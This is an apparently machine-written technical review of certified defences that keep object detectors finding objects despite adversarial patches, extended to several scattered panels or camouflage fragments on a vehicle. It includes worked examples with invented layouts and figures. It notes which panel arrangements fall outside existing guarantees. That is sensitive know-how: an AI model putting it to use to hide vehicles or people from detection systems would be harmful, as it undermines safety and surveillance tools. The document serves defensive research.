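# Certifying object detectors against several patches and scattered camouflage

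## What a certificate against adversarial patches promises

An object detector is a model that finds and names the objects in an image. Driverless cars, surveillance cameras and identity checks depend on such models. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that can make a detector miss an object when placed on or near it. Many early defences failed once attackers took them into account, which led to work on certificates. A certificate is a proof that the detector will still report an object whatever the attacker prints, as long as the print stays inside a stated region of the image. Nearly all published certificates allow the attacker only one patch.

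### What a detector reports and how to score it

A detector takes an image x, W pixels wide and H pixels high, and returns a list of boxes. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) represents each box as (x_min, y_min, x_max, y_max, ℓ, c). The four coordinates define a rectangle, ℓ is a class label such as "car", and c is a confidence between 0 and 1. The operator sets a confidence threshold, and the detector drops every box below it.

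Researchers score a detector on test images in which people have drawn the true box around every object. A reported box is correct if its label matches and it overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is usually measured by Intersection over Union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a common minimum is 0.5. Correct boxes are true positives (TP), all other reported boxes are false positives (FP), and objects without a correct box are false negatives (FN). Precision is TP/(TP + FP), the share of reported boxes that are correct. Recall is TP/(TP + FN), the share of objects that the detector found. Lowering the confidence threshold tends to raise recall and lower precision, so papers often give average precision (AP), which averages precision over levels of recall.

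A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object that is there, which lowers recall. An attacker could also try to create false boxes or change labels. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) prioritizes hiding attacks because a car will still brake if it mistakes one obstacle for another, but not if it detects nothing.

### The attacker's options, written down

The threat model is the full list of pixel regions that the attacker may alter. Xiang and colleagues describe one region by a grid r with one entry per pixel, 0 where the attacker may paint and 1 everywhere else. (Xiang and Mittal use the opposite convention, with 1 inside the patch.) The set R holds every region from which the attacker may choose. The attacked image is then

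x′ = x ⊙ r + x″ ⊙ (1 − r), with r in R,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and x″ is the attacker's own picture. The first term keeps the original scene outside the region. The second puts the attacker's content inside it.

The content x″ is unrestricted, so the attacker may use colours that no printer can produce, ignore the lighting, and design the patch with full knowledge of the detector and its defence. Xiang and colleagues concede that this makes their certificates over-conservative against real printed patches. The only restrictions are in R, which defines the number of patches and their allowed shapes, sizes and positions. A typical R contains every position of one square that takes up 1% of the image.

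For an object with true box b_gt, the certificate guarantees that for every x′ the attacker can make, the output contains a box with the right label that covers enough of b_gt. This guarantee cannot be stated without an R. The ObjectSeeker defence runs without any information about the patch, but the ObjectSeeker paper points out that certification cannot, since no proof holds against an attacker of unknown power. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a benchmark of patch defences, lists the limitation of certified methods as their need for strict assumptions about the attacker, including a patch size and a number of patches fixed in advance.

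### Why a test against known attacks is not enough

An easier alternative is to run the best available attack and count how often the model still gives the right answer. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) showed in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* that this count can be misleading. They attacked two defences for image classifiers (models that give one label to a whole image) with a 42 × 42 patch that covered about 2% of the image and could sit only in a corner. One defence, Local Gradient Smoothing, damps the regions where pixel values change sharply, as they tend to inside a patch. The classifier kept 78% accuracy against an attack that ignored the smoothing, but only 14% when the attack was optimised with the smoothing step included. With the other defence, Digital Watermarking, accuracy fell from 56% to 13% in the same way.

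Accuracy under a known attack is thus only an upper bound on accuracy under the best attack. Similarly, *IPG* (2025) warns that a model trained on patches may resist only those used in training. A certificate instead gives a lower bound on accuracy under the best attack within R. If the proof succeeds, the object is safe from every attack within R, however well optimised. The object may still be safe if the proof fails, because the check can be too coarse to establish it.

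After their work on attacks, Chiang and colleagues developed the first certified patch defence, which covered only classifiers. It let every pixel inside the patch range from 0 to 1 and computed how much the network's output could change. The method is now mainly of historical interest, but research on certified patch defences continues, with *MRCert* (2026) a recent example.

The standard score for detectors is certified recall, the share of labelled objects for which the certificate succeeds. It depends on the confidence threshold, since a detector that reports more objects on clean images has more objects to certify. Papers therefore report it at a fixed clean recall, commonly 0.8 on PASCAL VOC (photographs with 20 object classes) and 0.6 on the harder COCO dataset (80 classes).

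The certification procedure needs an object's true bounding box, so it runs on annotated test images and cannot run in the field, where no one has drawn that box. Users can therefore learn from certified recall what fraction of similar objects the guarantee would cover, but not whether it covers the object now in front of the camera.

### How much of the object must the box cover?

A patch that lies over an object may leave only part of it recognisable, so the certificates for hiding attacks ask for less than the ordinary benchmark does. They replace IoU by Intersection over Area (IoA):

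IoA(b_gt, b′) = |b_gt ∩ b′| / |b_gt|.

IoA is the fraction of the true box that the reported box b′ covers, or 0 if the labels differ. The certificate requires IoA > T, where the threshold T lies between 0 and 1.

Most headline results use T = 0. Because the inequality is strict, the detector must report a box that overlaps the object, but any amount of overlap is enough. In an invented example, a pedestrian's true box is 60 pixels wide and 200 high, and the detector reports only a 60 × 10 box around the shoes. IoA is 600/12,000 = 0.05, which is a success at T = 0. IoU is also 0.05, which would count as a miss on the ordinary benchmark.

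The results of Xiang and colleagues on KITTI, a set of driving images, show how loose this is. At a clean recall of 80%, they certified 82.3% of objects against a distant patch. Certified recall can exceed clean recall only because the two use different criteria.

IoA also does not penalise boxes that are too large. A box around the whole image has an IoA of 1 with the pedestrian but an IoU of only 0.02, and it gives almost no information about where the pedestrian is. A defence that always produced such boxes would score very badly on clean images, where IoU still applies, but the certificate allows them during an attack. Xiang and colleagues built a variant that certifies IoU above 0.5. With the YOLOR detector, it reached 48.3% on VOC and 37.8% on COCO, but only for patches far from the object.

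Xiang and Mittal argue that T = 0 is good enough because a car that detects part of a pedestrian has enough information to stop. That seems right for braking. Xiang and colleagues accept T = 0 for counting objects or finding traffic signs, but suggest a larger T for a robot that has to steer around large obstacles.

### Far, close and over

The position of the patch matters at least as much as T. The literature sorts placements into three groups, called over, close and far. *ObjectSeeker* defines an over placement as one with altered pixels inside the object's box. In a far placement, every altered pixel is more than 10% of the image's height or width away from the object, measured along the matching axis. A close placement is anything in between. The attacker may pick any position within a group, and the certificate must hold for all of them.

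These are the certified recalls of Xiang and colleagues for YOLOR on VOC, against one square patch of 1% of the image:

| Placement | Certified recall at T = 0 | Averaged over values of T |
|---|---|---|
| Far | 58.9% | 34.5% |
| Close | 46.7% | 25.7% |
| Over | 18.0% | 4.35% |

The over row matters for anything attached to the target itself. Certified recall in this row also drops the most under a stricter T, because the attacker can put the patch in the middle of the object and leave only fragments on either side. Some objects could never be certified because they are smaller than the patch, which can cover them. These make up 9.7% of the objects in VOC and 47.2% in COCO. If the attacker may choose any position in the image, certified recall is the same as for over placement.

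Xiang and Mittal define the categories differently. In their paper, a patch is "over" an object if it lies totally over it, and "close" if it is less than eight cells away on the coarse grid of features that their network computes from the image. The "close" figures from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

### Recovery or an alarm

The guarantee described so far, that the detector still reports the object, is a recovery guarantee. A weaker, alert-only guarantee ensures that an attack is either harmless or raises an alarm. *PatchCensor* (2021) uses the usual names for the two, certified recovery and certified detection. The second name is confusing here because the defence detects the attack, not the object. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes certified detection as ensuring that every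 harmful patched version of a certified image is caught.

DetectorGuard gives an alert-only certificate. It compares an ordinary detector's boxes with a second, more patch-resistant map of where objects are, and for a certified object it either reports part of the object or raises an alert. ObjectSeeker gives a recovery certificate, and can also certify the label, by running the detector on many partly masked copies of the image.

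An alarm is useful when someone can act on it, such as a driver who can take control. However, the defence will sometimes raise false alarms on clean images. DetectorGuard did so on 4.0% of clean images with the YOLOv4 detector on VOC. An attacker who only wants to stop the system from working may also be satisfied with triggering an alarm every time.

For detectors scored by IoA, an alert-only guarantee is closer to a recovery guarantee than it looks, though *PatchCleanser* (2021), on image classifiers, naturally treats it as the weaker of the two. Xiang and colleagues explain that any alert-only defence can formally become a recovery defence with the same certified recall if it reports one image-sized box for every class whenever it would raise an alarm. Each box has an IoA of 1 with any object of its class, but the output under attack is useless. The trick fails under IoU. A claim of recovery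 at T = 0 therefore means little by itself, and its value depends on what boxes the defence actually produces.

### Why one patch

The threat model assumes a single contiguous region because one printed sticker is the obvious physical attack to consider first. Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, note that an attacker can print a patch, place it in a scene and fool several models despite changes of scale, rotation and brightness. Since the attacker may leave part of the region unchanged, a certificate for a square also covers every shape that fits inside that square.

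The other reasons are mathematical. Chiang and colleagues count (m − n + 1)² possible positions for a square patch n pixels wide in an image m pixels wide and high. A 32-pixel patch in a 416-pixel image therefore has 385² = 148,225 possible positions, which a computer can go through one by one. For two patches of that size, Xiang and Mittal put the number of combinations above 10¹⁰.

A single patch is also easy to hide. Let m now stand for a mask, a grid with 0 at the pixels that the defender blanks out and 1 elsewhere. Suppose that m is 0 wherever r is 0. Then m ⊙ (1 − r) is zero everywhere, the attacker's term drops out of the formula, and

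x′ ⊙ m = x ⊙ m.

When a mask covers the whole patch, the masked attacked image is identical to the masked clean image, whatever the attacker painted. If the detector finds the object in the masked clean image, it therefore also finds it in the masked attacked image. The defense must still ensure that later processing does not discard the detected box. A mask that covers one compact patch is easy to find and often leaves much of the object visible.

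Xiang and Mittal give a reason to think that assuming a single patch is nearly general. A detector relies mostly on the pixels around an object to detect it, so several patches do the most harm when they are close to the object, and hence to each other. One larger patch can then cover them all. This argument is reasonable for two stickers side by side, but much less convincing for pieces spread from one end of an object to the other, because a patch that covers them all may also cover the object, and nobody can certify the detection of a completely hidden object.

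The formula for x′ does not require the zeros of r to form one block, so the definition of a certificate stays the same if they lie in six places. But the list of regions becomes much longer, and a mask that hides all of them may leave little of the object for the detector to find. What happens to the proof when R contains several separate regions?

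## Describing scattered elements as a threat model

To certify an object against several patches, the defender first has to write down R. From here on, an element means one separate altered region on or near a target, such as a sticker, a panel or a fragment of net. The defender can turn a handful of elements into an R in several ways, and the choice largely determines whether a certificate can succeed.

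Recent papers offer little help with scattered elements because they still assume one compact patch. *MRCert* models the patch as a contiguous square. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a defence for image classifiers, assumes a solid rectangle of known size and unknown location, and leaves unknown sizes to future work.

### Six panels on a vehicle

In an invented example, an image 1,000 pixels wide and 600 high shows a vehicle whose true box is 300 pixels wide and 150 high. The vehicle carries six panels of 30 × 30 pixels, which together alter 5,400 pixels, or 12% of the box and 0.9% of the image. Their combined area is slightly smaller than the 1% patch used in the standard tests. No paper reports these calculated figures.

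The panels form two rows of three. The table gives each panel's top-left corner, measured from the top-left corner of the vehicle's box.

| Layout | x | y | Enclosing rectangle | Share of the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 135, 270 | 0, 120 | 300 × 150 | 100% |
| B | 45, 135, 225 | 30, 90 | 210 × 90 | 42% |

In layout A the panels sit in the four corners of the box and halfway along its top and bottom edges. In layout B they sit nearer the middle.

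A useful R has to allow for panel positions that the defender doesn't know in advance. If the defender knew the exact layout, R would contain a single region, and one mask made of six small squares would leave 88% of the box visible. However, the guarantee would no longer hold if the attacker moved a panel by even one pixel.

### Three descriptions and what each one loses

Let P be the set of pixels that the attacker alters. The simplest description is the enclosing rectangle, the smallest rectangle that contains all the elements. R then holds every position of a rectangle of that size, and P may be any set of pixels inside one such rectangle. This reduces the problem to a single patch, so the existing certificates apply. However, the proof must now allow for an attacker who also alters the clean pixels between the elements. The attacker then controls 18,900 pixels instead of 5,400 in layout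 B, and the entire vehicle in layout A.

R can instead allow K patches, each up to a maximum size and placed anywhere. In the example K is 6, and P has to fit inside six squares of 30 × 30. *MRCert* builds a two-patch set this way, applying a second patch to every image that one patch can produce. It needs this set because an image that reaches a deployed classifier may already carry a patch. The gaps between the patches now stay clean, but R does not restrict how the patches are arranged, so it includes layouts A and B and also six panels in a corner of the sky or side by side along the vehicle's windows. The defender must also choose K, and the guarantee does not cover a seventh panel.

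A pixel budget also leaves the shapes unspecified. It limits P to at most n pixels, which can lie anywhere. This is called an L0 bound. With n = 5,400, it covers the six panels, sixty smaller ones, or a net with ragged edges, as long as the total stays within the budget. But it also allows attacks much finer than any panel. The vehicle's box divides into 5,000 blocks of 3 × 3 pixels, so the attacker can alter the centre of every block without exceeding the budget. No clean square larger than 2 × 2 would then remain on the vehicle. Six panels with the same total area leave large parts of the vehicle untouched. In layout A, for example, a clean band 90 pixels high runs its full length.

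### Which certificate covers which

If every region in one set, R₁, fits inside some region in another set, R₂, then a certificate for R₂ is also a certificate for R₁. As with shapes inside a square, the attacker may leave the extra pixels unchanged.

Six 30 × 30 patches alter at most 5,400 pixels, so a certificate for that pixel budget covers six patches placed anywhere. A certificate for six patches placed anywhere covers both layouts and any smaller number of patches. It also covers a single 90 × 60 patch, because six of the squares can tile that rectangle.

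The enclosing rectangle does not fit into this chain. A certificate for one 210 × 90 rectangle covers layout B and anything else that fits inside, even a hundred small stickers, but it does not cover layout A. A certificate for six patches does not imply the rectangle certificate either. To imply it, a certificate would have to cover 21 patches of 30 × 30 or a budget of 18,900 pixels.

The table applies the rule to five certificates, each of which allows every position in the image.

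| Certificate for | Covers layout A | Covers layout B | Covers six panels anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 77 × 77 square (about 1% of the image) | No | No | No |
| One 210 × 90 rectangle | No | Yes | No |
| One 300 × 150 rectangle | Yes | Yes | No |
| Six 30 × 30 patches | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Any 5,400 pixels | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The 300 × 150 certificate is of no practical use, because a rectangle that size can hide the whole vehicle. The 77 × 77 square, which corresponds to the usual published test, covers neither layout. Even if the attacker pushed the panels together, only four of the six would fit inside the square, although all six together have less area than the square. A published result for one 1% patch therefore gives no guarantee against these six panels.

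### Counting the placements

The certification procedure of Xiang and colleagues checks the regions in R one at a time. A single 30 × 30 panel has 971 × 571 = 554,441 possible positions in the example image, few enough for a computer to check. For two patches in an image of this size, Xiang and colleagues estimated more than 10¹¹ placements, so they checked only one in 2,500 pairs of positions, on 200 test images.

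Xiang and Mittal reduced the number of positions by counting them on their network's coarse feature grid, where many pixel positions coincide. This left about 1,600 positions for one patch and 1.4 million pairs of positions for two. Even then, they checked only a sixteenth of the pairs, on 50 images.

Both papers rightly call these experiments proofs of concept, because an object that passes on a sample of placements could fail on one that wasn't checked. The certified recall from a sample is therefore an upper limit on the certified recall from checking every placement on the same images.

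Sampling hardly helps with six panels, because there are about 4 × 10³¹ ways to place them in the image. Even if they must lie entirely on the vehicle, where each has 271 × 121 = 32,791 positions, about 1.7 × 10²⁴ placements remain. Checking these at a billion per second would take about 55 million years. For a budget of 5,400 free pixels, the number of possible sets has more than 13,000 digits. A proof for scattered elements therefore has to handle huge numbers of placements at once.

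### Equal area is not equal difficulty

Two experiments suggest that a threat model needs to account for the number of altered pieces as well as their total area.

*PatchCleanser*, whose defence masks the image in two rounds, compared two squares each covering 1% of the image with one square covering 2%, using samples of 500 test images. On ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, certified accuracy was 63.2% against the single square and 45.8% against the pair. On CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten classes, the figures were 91.2% and 76.6%. Certified accuracy is only a lower bound, so some of the drop may come from a looser proof, because the check for two patches has to hide more of the image.

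Xiang and Mittal ran a similar comparison for detectors on their 50 images. The table below gives their certified recalls, along with the number of affected grid cells calculated from their formula. A patch p pixels wide can corrupt at most ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉ features along each axis, where r = 33 is the width in pixels of the area each feature depends on, s = 8 is the spacing between features, and the brackets mean rounding up.

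| Patches | Altered pixels | Grid cells affected, at most | Certified recall, close | Certified recall, over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 64 | 22.4% | 8.7% |
| Two 16 × 16 | 512 | 72 | 19.3% | 5.0% |
| Two 24 × 24 | 1,152 | 98 | 18.6% | 3.1% |
| Two 32 × 32 | 2,048 | 128 | 18.0% | 3.1% |

Certified recall is lower against two 16 × 16 patches than against one 32 × 32 patch, even though the two patches alter half as many pixels. This may be because they affect more cells. Each patch also corrupts features centred just outside its edges, and two small patches have more edge for their area than one large patch. On the same network, the six panels of layout A would affect up to 384 cells (6 × 64), compared with up to 192 if they were joined into one 90 × 60 patch. Two patches also let the attacker cover two important parts of an object at once.

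The sample is small. The percentages fit a total of 161 objects, so the drop from 8.7% to 3.1% would be from 14 objects to 5. Xiang and Mittal conclude that two 24 × 24 patches are more effective than one 32 × 32 patch only when the two patches lie over the object. But their figure for close patches also falls, from 22.4% to 18.6%.

### When one larger patch can replace several

Xiang and Mittal argue that one larger patch can usually stand in for several small ones, because patches that hide an object must lie close to it and hence close to each other. If this were always true, describing scattered elements as a separate threat model would matter little.

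Their results give some support to the idea that distant patches do little harm. Certified recall against far patches was 27.3% for all four combinations in the table. But they defend against far placements because they cite attacks that hid objects with a distant patch.

Patches that are close to an object are not necessarily close to each other, because two patches on the same object can be as far apart as the object is long. If one panel is on a vehicle's bonnet and another is on its tailgate, a rectangle that contains both runs almost the full length of the vehicle. The important quantity is how much of the object the enclosing rectangle leaves visible, not the distance between the patches in pixels. More than 36.5% of the objects in VOC and 75.9% of those in KITTI are smaller than a 64 × 64 square. On an object of exactly that size, two 32 × 32 patches in opposite corners touch at the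 centre, but the rectangle around them still covers the whole object.

In layout A, the rectangle enclosing the panels is the vehicle's entire box. A certificate based on that rectangle is impossible because it leaves none of the box clean, even though the panels themselves leave 88% of it clean.

For layout B the reduction is at least possible. The 210 × 90 rectangle leaves 58% of the box uncovered, as a frame 45 pixels wide at the sides and 30 pixels high at the top and bottom. Whether a detector still recognises a vehicle from this frame needs testing. The rectangle takes up 3.15% of the image. Xiang and colleagues tested single square patches covering 1% to 10% of the image and found that certified recall against over placements fell gradually as the patch grew. Recall was only 18.0% at 1%, so a high figure for layout B is unlikely.

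Spacing alone can determine whether scattered elements can be usefully reduced to one enclosing rectangle. The reduction loses little for tight clusters but fails for elements spread over the target. If six panels stand in two rows of three with the same gap of g pixels between neighbours, their enclosing rectangle measures (90 + 2g) × (60 + g) pixels. It covers 12% of the vehicle's box with no gap, 17% with a gap of 10 pixels, 30% with a gap of 30, and 90% with a gap of 90, although the panels and their total area stay the same.

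A middle option is to merge some of the elements. In layout A, one 300 × 30 strip covers the top row of panels and another covers the bottom row. This reduces the problem from six patches to two, which cover at most 40% of the box wherever they lie. Three upright strips of 30 × 150 cover at most 30%. Each extra patch leaves more of the vehicle's pixels uncovered but makes the list of placements much longer.

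### Fragments of unknown shape

So far the elements have been upright squares, but net fragments and torn fabric have irregular shapes. R can contain any pattern of pixels, so the defender can enter a known outline exactly. However, cloth folds, and its outline changes with the camera angle, so R would need a separate entry for every outline that might appear.

Wrapping each fragment in a rectangle avoids this, because a certificate for the rectangle covers every shape inside it. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a circle inside a 1% square, where the wrapping wastes about a fifth of the square. A thin diagonal strip wastes much more. A strip 60 pixels long and 6 wide has an area of 360 pixels, but the upright square around it is about 47 pixels wide and contains some 2,200. Four squares of about 15 × 15 along the strip would need only about 900 pixels, but they would turn one patch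 into four.

The defender may not know the proportions of the rectangle either. *PatchCleanser* works through this case for an image of 224 × 224 pixels, where the attacker may use any rectangle of up to 1% of the image, or about 502 pixels. Thousands of shapes meet this condition, from long thin lines to a 22 × 22 square, but six rectangles are enough to cover them all. The proof goes through the possible heights:

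| Height of the patch | Greatest possible width | Covering rectangle (height × width) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 224 | 5 × 224 |
| 6 to 12 | 83 | 12 × 83 |
| 13 to 23 | 38 | 23 × 38 |
| 24 to 39 | 20 | 39 × 20 |
| 40 to 84 | 12 | 84 × 12 |
| 85 to 224 | 5 | 224 × 5 |

In each row, the area limit allows the greatest width at the smallest height. For instance, a patch 13 pixels high can be at most 38 pixels wide. The covering rectangle has the greatest height and greatest width in its row, so every patch in the row fits inside it.

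These rectangles have between 1.6 and 2.2 times the permitted area of the patches they replace. On ImageNet, certified accuracy fell from 68.2% for a square patch covering 1% of the image to 49.8% for a rectangle of any shape with the same area. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because an attacker who can choose the shape is stronger. Xiang and colleagues tested nine proportions separately on their detector, from 16:1 to 1:16, and certified recall against patches placed over the object ranged from 16.8% to 21.3%. Each figure assumes the attacker can use only one shape. If the attacker could choose any of the nine for each object, certified recall would be no higher than 16.8%.

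For net fragments, the area limit must apply to the rectangle around the fragment, not the fragment itself. A one-pixel-wide thread along the diagonal of a 224 × 224 image alters less than 0.5% of the pixels, yet none of the six rectangles covers it. The defender should also round sizes up, because an overestimate mainly lowers certified accuracy, whereas an underestimate, as *PatchCleanser* points out, undermines the guarantee.

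Adding fragments increases the number of possible combinations of shapes as well as positions. If each of six fragments may need any of six covering rectangles, there are 462 combinations of shapes, even before counting positions.

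## Masking a detector against two or more patches

A defender who does not know a fragment's shape can use masks that work for any shape, as ObjectSeeker does. Xiang and colleagues designed it for one patch, but the proof requires only a mask that hides every altered pixel and leaves enough of the object for the detector to find, so they also tested it against two patches. Apart from the small DetectorGuard experiment described above, this seems to be the only published test of a certified detector against more than one patch.

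### Half-image masks

ObjectSeeker draws k vertical and k horizontal lines across the image at even spacing. For each line, one mask blanks out everything on one side and a second mask blanks out everything on the other, so the 2k lines give 4k masks. The default of k = 30 gives 120 masks. The detector runs once on each masked image and once on the original, for a total of 121 runs.

In the example image of 1,000 × 600 pixels, k = 30 puts the vertical lines 33 pixels apart and the horizontal lines 20 pixels apart. Suppose a patch covers the left end of the vehicle. A vertical line just to the right of the patch gives a mask that blanks out everything to the left of the line, including the patch, and leaves the rest of the vehicle visible to the detector. If the patch is larger or has a ragged outline, a line a little further to the right gives a mask that covers it. The defence therefore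 runs the same way whatever the patch looks like. Different masks can also work for different objects in the same image.

The drawback is that a half-image mask hides much more than the patch. If a 77 × 77 patch (1% of the image) sits in the middle of the vehicle, a mask that covers it leaves only one part of the vehicle visible, either to the left of the patch, to the right, above or below. The largest of these parts is 37% of the vehicle's box, although the patch covers only 13%.

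### Pruning the boxes

If the detector finds a car in the original image, it will find it again in dozens of masked images, often with a box around only part of the car. Xiang and colleagues switched the pruning off and confirmed that reporting all these boxes gives high recall but very low precision. They call a box from the original image a base box, b_b, and a box from a masked image a masked box, b_m.

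ObjectSeeker first discards every masked box that a base box of the same class largely covers. The condition is

|b_m ∩ b_b| / |b_m| > τ,

with τ = 0.6 by default. On a clean image this removes most of the masked boxes and leaves the base boxes as the output.

If a patch hides the car in the original image, there is no base box for the car, so ObjectSeeker keeps the car's masked boxes. It then uses the clustering algorithm DBSCAN to group the remaining masked boxes when at least 90% of one lies inside another, and replaces each group with its union. The final output consists of these merged boxes and all the base boxes.

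Masked boxes also have to meet a stricter confidence threshold. If γ_b is the threshold for base boxes, the threshold for masked boxes is

γ_m = max(α, γ_b + (1 − γ_b)·β),

where α = β = 0.8 for the YOLOR detector on VOC. A base threshold of 0.5 thus becomes 0.9 for masked boxes. A lower γ_m would certify more objects but add false boxes on clean images.

### The certification condition

If a mask hides all of the region r that the attacker altered, the detector reports the same boxes as it would on the masked clean image. However, the attacker can still interfere with the pruning. The unmasked image contains the patch, so the proof has to assume that the attacker can create any base box. It also has to assume that the attacker controls the boxes from every masked image that leaves part of the patch visible.

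Let b_m be a box from a masked image with no altered pixels, and let |b_m \ b_gt| be the area of b_m that lies outside the object's true box. The certification procedure accepts b_m if

(|b_m|·τ − |b_m \ b_gt|) / |b_gt| > T.

This is enough even if a base box b_b causes ObjectSeeker to discard b_m, because b_b must then overlap b_m by more than |b_m|·τ. At most |b_m \ b_gt| of this overlap can lie outside the object, so b_b covers more than |b_m|·τ − |b_m \ b_gt| of the object. ObjectSeeker never discards base boxes, so b_b is in the output and meets the guarantee in place of b_m.

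If no base box removes b_m, then b_m covers |b_m| − |b_m \ b_gt| of the object, which is at least as much, since τ is at most 1. Merging can't reduce this coverage, because the union of several boxes contains each of them. In both cases the output includes a box with IoA > T.

Suppose the detector sees only a horizontal band of the vehicle and reports a 300 × 80 box that lies inside the true 300 × 150 box. The left side of the condition is 0.6 × 24,000 / 45,000 = 0.32. The procedure can therefore certify that ObjectSeeker will always report a box that covers more than 32% of the vehicle. If the reported box were 360 pixels wide and extended 60 pixels outside the true box, the value would fall to 0.28.

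At T = 0, the condition becomes |b_m \ b_gt| < τ·|b_m|. With τ = 0.6, a box passes if more than 40% of it lies on the object, even if it covers very little of the object. A perfect box gives the highest possible value, τ, so ObjectSeeker can't certify any object at T = 0.6 or above with the default settings. A larger τ would raise this limit but let more duplicate boxes survive on clean images.

The procedure certifies the object only if it finds an acceptable box for every region in R. The boxes for different regions can come from different masks.

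### Results for one patch

The table extends the earlier YOLOR figures for one 1% patch at T = 0 to other datasets and to Swin, a transformer-based detector. Clean recall is 0.8 on VOC and KITTI, and 0.6 on COCO.

| Dataset | Detector | Far | Close | Over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | YOLOR | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| VOC | Swin | 68.0% | 55.2% | 22.5% |
| COCO | YOLOR | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
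| COCO | Swin | 34.9% | 24.8% | 11.7% |
| KITTI | YOLOR | 82.3% | 48.9% | 10.3% |
| KITTI | Swin | 68.8% | 43.7% | 10.5% |

On clean VOC images, ObjectSeeker reduced YOLOR's average precision only slightly, from 94.3% to 92.9%. DetectorGuard, applied to the same detector, certified 32.7%, 25.1% and 12.0% for the three placements.

KITTI's driving images are the closest match to the vehicle example. They also show the widest gap between placements, probably because many of their objects are small. The relevant figure for panels fixed to a vehicle is about 10%, which applies to a single patch.

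All the figures in the table are for guarantees that also cover the class label. When Xiang and colleagues ignored labels during pruning, certified recall for YOLOR on VOC rose to 61.9%, 49.8% and 21.5%. A detector given only part of an object sometimes mistakes a car for a bus or a motorbike for a bicycle. An operator who only needs to know that some vehicle is present could accept the weaker guarantee, which doesn't cover the label.

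### Two patches from pairs of masks

To handle two patches, Xiang and colleagues combined masks in pairs. If one mask hides the first patch and another hides the second, applying both hides all the altered pixels. The proof stays the same because it doesn't depend on the number of patches.

The two-patch test used every pair of masks from a set of 40 (k = 10). The attacker had two square patches, each covering 0.5% of the image, so the total patch area was the same as in the single-patch test.

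| | One 1% patch | Two 0.5% patches |
|---|---|---|
| Certified recall, far | 58.9% | 51.7% |
| Certified recall, close | 46.7% | 24.6% |
| Certified recall, over | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Test images | About 5,000 | 200 |
| Basic masks | 120 | 40 |
| Placements checked | All | 1 in 2,500 |

Clean average precision on the 200 images was 94.4% both with and without the defence, so the additional masks did not noticeably harm ordinary detection.

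The drop in certified recall reflects differences between the tests as well as the second patch, as the lower half of the table shows. The two-patch test used a small subset of images. It also checked only a sample of placements, which can make the result too high, and used a coarser grid, which can make it too low.

The coarser grid should matter little for far patches. With k = 10, the lines are about 9% of the image's width or height apart. A far patch is more than 10% away from the object, so there is always a line between them, and a mask can hide the patch without touching the object. Consistent with this, Xiang and colleagues report a single-patch certified recall of 58.8% with k = 10, apparently for far patches, and 58.9% with k = 30. The fall to 51.7% with two patches therefore probably has other causes, such as the loss of more of the object's surroundings or the different set of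 images.

The grid matters more for close patches. Suppose two patches touch the left and right ends of the example vehicle, which is 300 pixels long. The masks have to cut at the nearest grid lines inside the vehicle, which leaves between 182 and 273 pixels of its length visible with k = 10 and at least 264 with k = 30. Some of the drop from 46.7% to 24.6% may therefore come from the grid. A single-patch test on the same 200 images with the same 40 masks would have separated these effects, but Xiang and colleagues did not run one.

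Even so, 5.1% for patches over the object is a low starting point for six panels. A finer grid might raise it, but four more panels would lower it.

### Why the masks stop multiplying

The number of mask combinations grows exponentially with the number of masks combined. Forty masks give 40² = 1,600 ordered pairs, and choosing one mask for each of six panels gives 40⁶, or about 4 billion combinations. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* describes ObjectSeeker's cost as growing exponentially with the number of patches, and attributes this to the enumeration of patch locations. But only the certification procedure enumerates locations, while the deployed defence runs the detector on a fixed set of masked images.

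Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025) raise a related objection in *SpaNN*, that the two-patch version of ObjectSeeker takes a lot of computation and, unlike the original, depends on information about the attack. This is fair for the version that Xiang and colleagues tested, where the defender has to assume two patches to use pairs. SpaNN raises an alarm for any number of patches but offers no proof.

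Neither problem is inherent in half-image masks. No paper gives the following analysis, but it uses only the definition of the masks.

Each half-image mask leaves a rectangle visible, and the overlap of rectangles is also a rectangle, so any combination of these masks leaves a rectangle visible. If several masks blank out the left side of the image, only the one that reaches furthest to the right has any effect. The same is true of the other three sides. Any combination of half-image masks is therefore equivalent to at most four masks, one for each side.

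With k = 10, the left and right sides of the rectangle can be any two of the ten vertical lines and two image edges, which gives 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 choices. The top and bottom also have 66 choices, so there are 66² = 4,356 possible rectangles, including the whole image.

Fewer patches need fewer cuts, because one cut per patch is enough. If a rectangular patch lies outside the visible rectangle, at least one side of the visible rectangle separates the two. The table gives the number of different masked views the detector has to process.

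| Patches | Cuts needed, at most | Views with k = 10 | Views with k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 120 |
| 2 | 2 | 530 | 4,590 |
| 3 | 3 | 2,330 | 56,790 |
| 4 or more | 4 | 4,355 | 246,015 |

For two patches and k = 10, the 530 views consist of 40 with one cut, 90 bands between two parallel cuts, and 400 corners between a vertical and a horizontal cut. The rest of the 1,600 pairs repeat one of these views or blank out the entire image.

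A defender who runs all 4,355 views no longer needs to know the number of patches, because the same views apply to four patches, six panels or a hundred scraps of net. This answers Byrd Victorica and colleagues' objection about prior information, but not their objection about computation.

In published timings on a single RTX A4000 graphics card, ObjectSeeker with k = 10 took 770.6 milliseconds per image at the default size of 1,280 pixels, or about 19 milliseconds per detector run. At that rate, 530 views would take roughly 10 seconds and 4,355 views about 82 seconds.

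With eight cards and images of 640 pixels, the time for k = 10 fell to 39.6 milliseconds, while certified recall fell only from 58.8% to 58.4%. If the time grows in proportion to the number of views, the full set would take about 4 seconds, which is too slow for driving but acceptable for searching recorded images. Shrinking the images to 320 pixels reduced certified recall to 41.2%.

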